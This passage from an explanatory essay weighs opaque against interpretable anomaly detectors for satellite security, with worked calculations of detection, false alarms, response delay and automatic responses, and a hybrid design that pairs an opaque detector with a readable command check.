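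The trial also shows why *d* × *c* is worth calculating. If the AI had found 80% of malicious emails and analysts had checked only those, they would have caught 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%. Analysts without AI, who checked every email, caught 79%, although this difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience. The AI's benefits were less time spent and fewer false alarms.

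The formula treats all attacks as equally serious. But the few attacks that only the opaque detector finds could include a takeover of the command link, which could matter more than ten cases of minor interference.

### Adding false alarms and delay

Suppose that, for every 100 attacks, each detector also raises 1,000 false alarms, and that analysts wrongly act on 5% of the opaque detector's false alarms but 10% of the readable one's, because its reasons sound convincing. The readable detector's team then catches ten more attacks but makes 100 needless responses instead of 50. The readable detector is the better choice only if a missed attack does more than five times as much harm as a needless response.

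A clear reason may instead help analysts dismiss false alarms, in which case the readable detector is better on both counts. The confirmation rate can also change. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes how frequent false alarms, high volume and time pressure make analysts less attentive and less consistent. A noisy detector can therefore lower *c* even if every alarm is readable.

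Explanations take time to read. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of earlier research, includes studies in which explanations slowed people down or increased their mental effort. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists the extra computing that explanations require during live investigations as a barrier to their use.

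To include delay, multiply each result by the share of the harm that a response can still prevent. Suppose that this share falls steadily from 100% at the moment of the alarm to zero after an hour. If analysts respond after 5 minutes with the opaque detector and 15 with the readable one, the results are

- opaque: 0.665 × 55/60 = 61.0%
- readable: 0.765 × 45/60 = 57.4%

The opaque detector is now ahead. The two would tie if the readable detector's team responded in just over 12 minutes.

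### When the response must be automatic

If a satellite has to respond between passes, no analyst is there to read or confirm a detection, so the readable detector loses its main advantage. Both values of *c* become 1, and the opaque detector stops 95% of attacks, compared with 90% for the readable one.

But nobody filters out false alarms either, so all 1,000 now lead to a response. If the opaque detector raised 200 more false alarms than the readable one, it would trigger 40 needless responses for each of its five extra successes. Before allowing an automatic response, operators need to know the false-alarm rate even more than the detection rate.

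They also need a probability. If *L* is the loss from ignoring a real threat and *C* is the cost of a needless response, responding pays when the probability that the threat is real is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If an attack would do 20 times as much harm as a needless response, it makes sense to respond at any probability above about 5%, even if most responses turn out to be needless. An operator can't tell from an anomaly score of 0.9, or from an explanation of it, whether the probability is above that threshold. To find out, engineers have to compare past scores with what actually happened.

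A readable detector still has some value when the response is automatic. Engineers can inspect it for bad rules before launch, and investigators can see afterwards why it acted.

### Three decisions

The balance between accuracy and interpretability depends on the decision. It is different for an analyst investigating an alarm, a network operator cutting off a ground terminal that an attacker may control, and a satellite that may have to dodge another object at short notice.

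| | Investigating an alarm | Isolating a ground terminal | Urgent avoidance manoeuvre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of missing a real threat | The attack continues until something else reveals it | The attacker may reach other terminals | Loss of the satellite, and debris that endangers others |
| Cost of a needless response | An analyst's time | A customer loses service | Fuel, lost work and perhaps a new close approach |
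| Time available | Often hours | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Reversibility | Complete | Good, if the terminal can reconnect | Poor, because the fuel is gone |
| Need for a later account | Modest | High, especially for the customer | Very high, for other operators, insurers and authorities |

A readable detector works best for investigating alarms, because analysts have time to use the reasons it gives, and their judgement determines how many attacks they catch. If only an opaque detector can find a certain kind of attack, its alarms are still worth investigating, because investigating a false alarm does little harm. Closing an alarm is dangerous because the attack may be real, so analysts should record their evidence when they close one.

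Waiting to isolate a ground terminal can do more harm than isolating one by mistake, because attackers can disable terminals by the thousand, as they did on the KA-SAT network. An operator could let an opaque detector isolate one terminal immediately, for a limited time, and have an analyst review the case. Letting the detector isolate terminals across a whole network would be dangerous, because a false alarm that disconnected 10,000 customers would cause the same disruption as an attack. A cap, such as 20 automatic isolations an hour, would limit the damage, and a person would have to approve any more. The customer will want a reason later, so the system should save the traffic that triggered the alarm.

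Delaying an urgent avoidance manoeuvre increases the fuel it needs. If a satellite in low orbit changes its speed along its path by Δ*v*, then after a time *t* equal to a whole number of orbits, it will be about 3 × Δ*v* × *t* from where it would have been. A change of one centimetre per second moves it 2.6 kilometres in a day, but only about 160 metres in one 90-minute orbit. Waiting until the last orbit therefore takes about 16 times as much fuel as manoeuvring a day ahead to move the satellite the same distance.

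Operators have less need of a black box for this decision because they can calculate the risk with orbital mechanics, in steps a person can follow. Many consider a manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. This threshold matches the formula above if a collision would cost roughly 10,000 times as much as a needless burn. A learned model might still estimate another spacecraft's position from images or predict whether it is about to turn. The satellite could use either result in the classical calculation, with run time assurance to check the resulting burn.

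A readable calculation can still be wrong if its inputs are false. An attacker who supplied fake tracking data could make a satellite waste fuel or move into danger, and every step of the calculation would look correct. A second, independent source of tracking data would be a better defence than a more detailed explanation.

People may not read explanations in an emergency. The experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* seldom asked for them, mainly because of time pressure, and found them useful mostly in retrospect. When they did ask, it was usually because the software disagreed with their own first decision. An urgent display could therefore show the recommended action and its deadline, offer the reasons only on request, and leave the full record for the investigation.

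### Combining an opaque detector with a readable check

Operators can use more than one model. Suppose that whenever the opaque detector raises an alarm, ordinary software searches the command records for a command that is not in the satellite's plan. As in the earlier example, it finds one for 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. If it finds one, the system responds automatically. Analysts review the remaining alarms, confirming 70% of the real ones and wrongly acting on 5% of the false ones.

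| Arrangement | Attacks stopped, out of 100 | Needless responses, out of 1,000 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque detector, analysts confirm | 66.5 | 50 |
| Readable detector, analysts confirm | 76.5 | 100 |
| Opaque detector, automatic response | 95 | 1,000 |
| Readable detector, automatic response | 90 | 1,000 |
| Opaque detector with command check, analysts review the rest | 92 | 98 |

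The combination stops almost as many attacks as the fully automatic opaque detector, with about a tenth of the needless responses. Anyone can also verify the reason for each automatic response, which is that the satellite received an unplanned command. This reason faithfully explains the system's decision to respond, even if nobody can explain the detector's alarm.

These figures depend on the check working equally well for every kind of attack, but it wouldn't, because some attacks, such as jamming, involve no command. Analysts would also probably confirm fewer than 70% of the remaining real alarms, because those alarms lack the most obvious clue. If analysts confirmed only 30% of them, the total would fall from 92 to 88, still better than either detector with analysts alone.

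An opaque model can also help engineers improve an interpretable one. Rudin recommends using black boxes to find out what level of performance is possible. If a neural network detects 95% of attacks and a set of rules detects 90%, engineers can study the attacks that only the network detected. Perhaps most of them are spoofed signals with a slightly wrong Doppler shift. Adding a rule for that error might remove most of the difference, and the operator could then use only the rules on the satellite.

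Rudin suggests a policy against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. A satellite operator could write the milder version into a contract today. Requiring the supplier to also report how many attacks analysts caught with each model would make it more useful.
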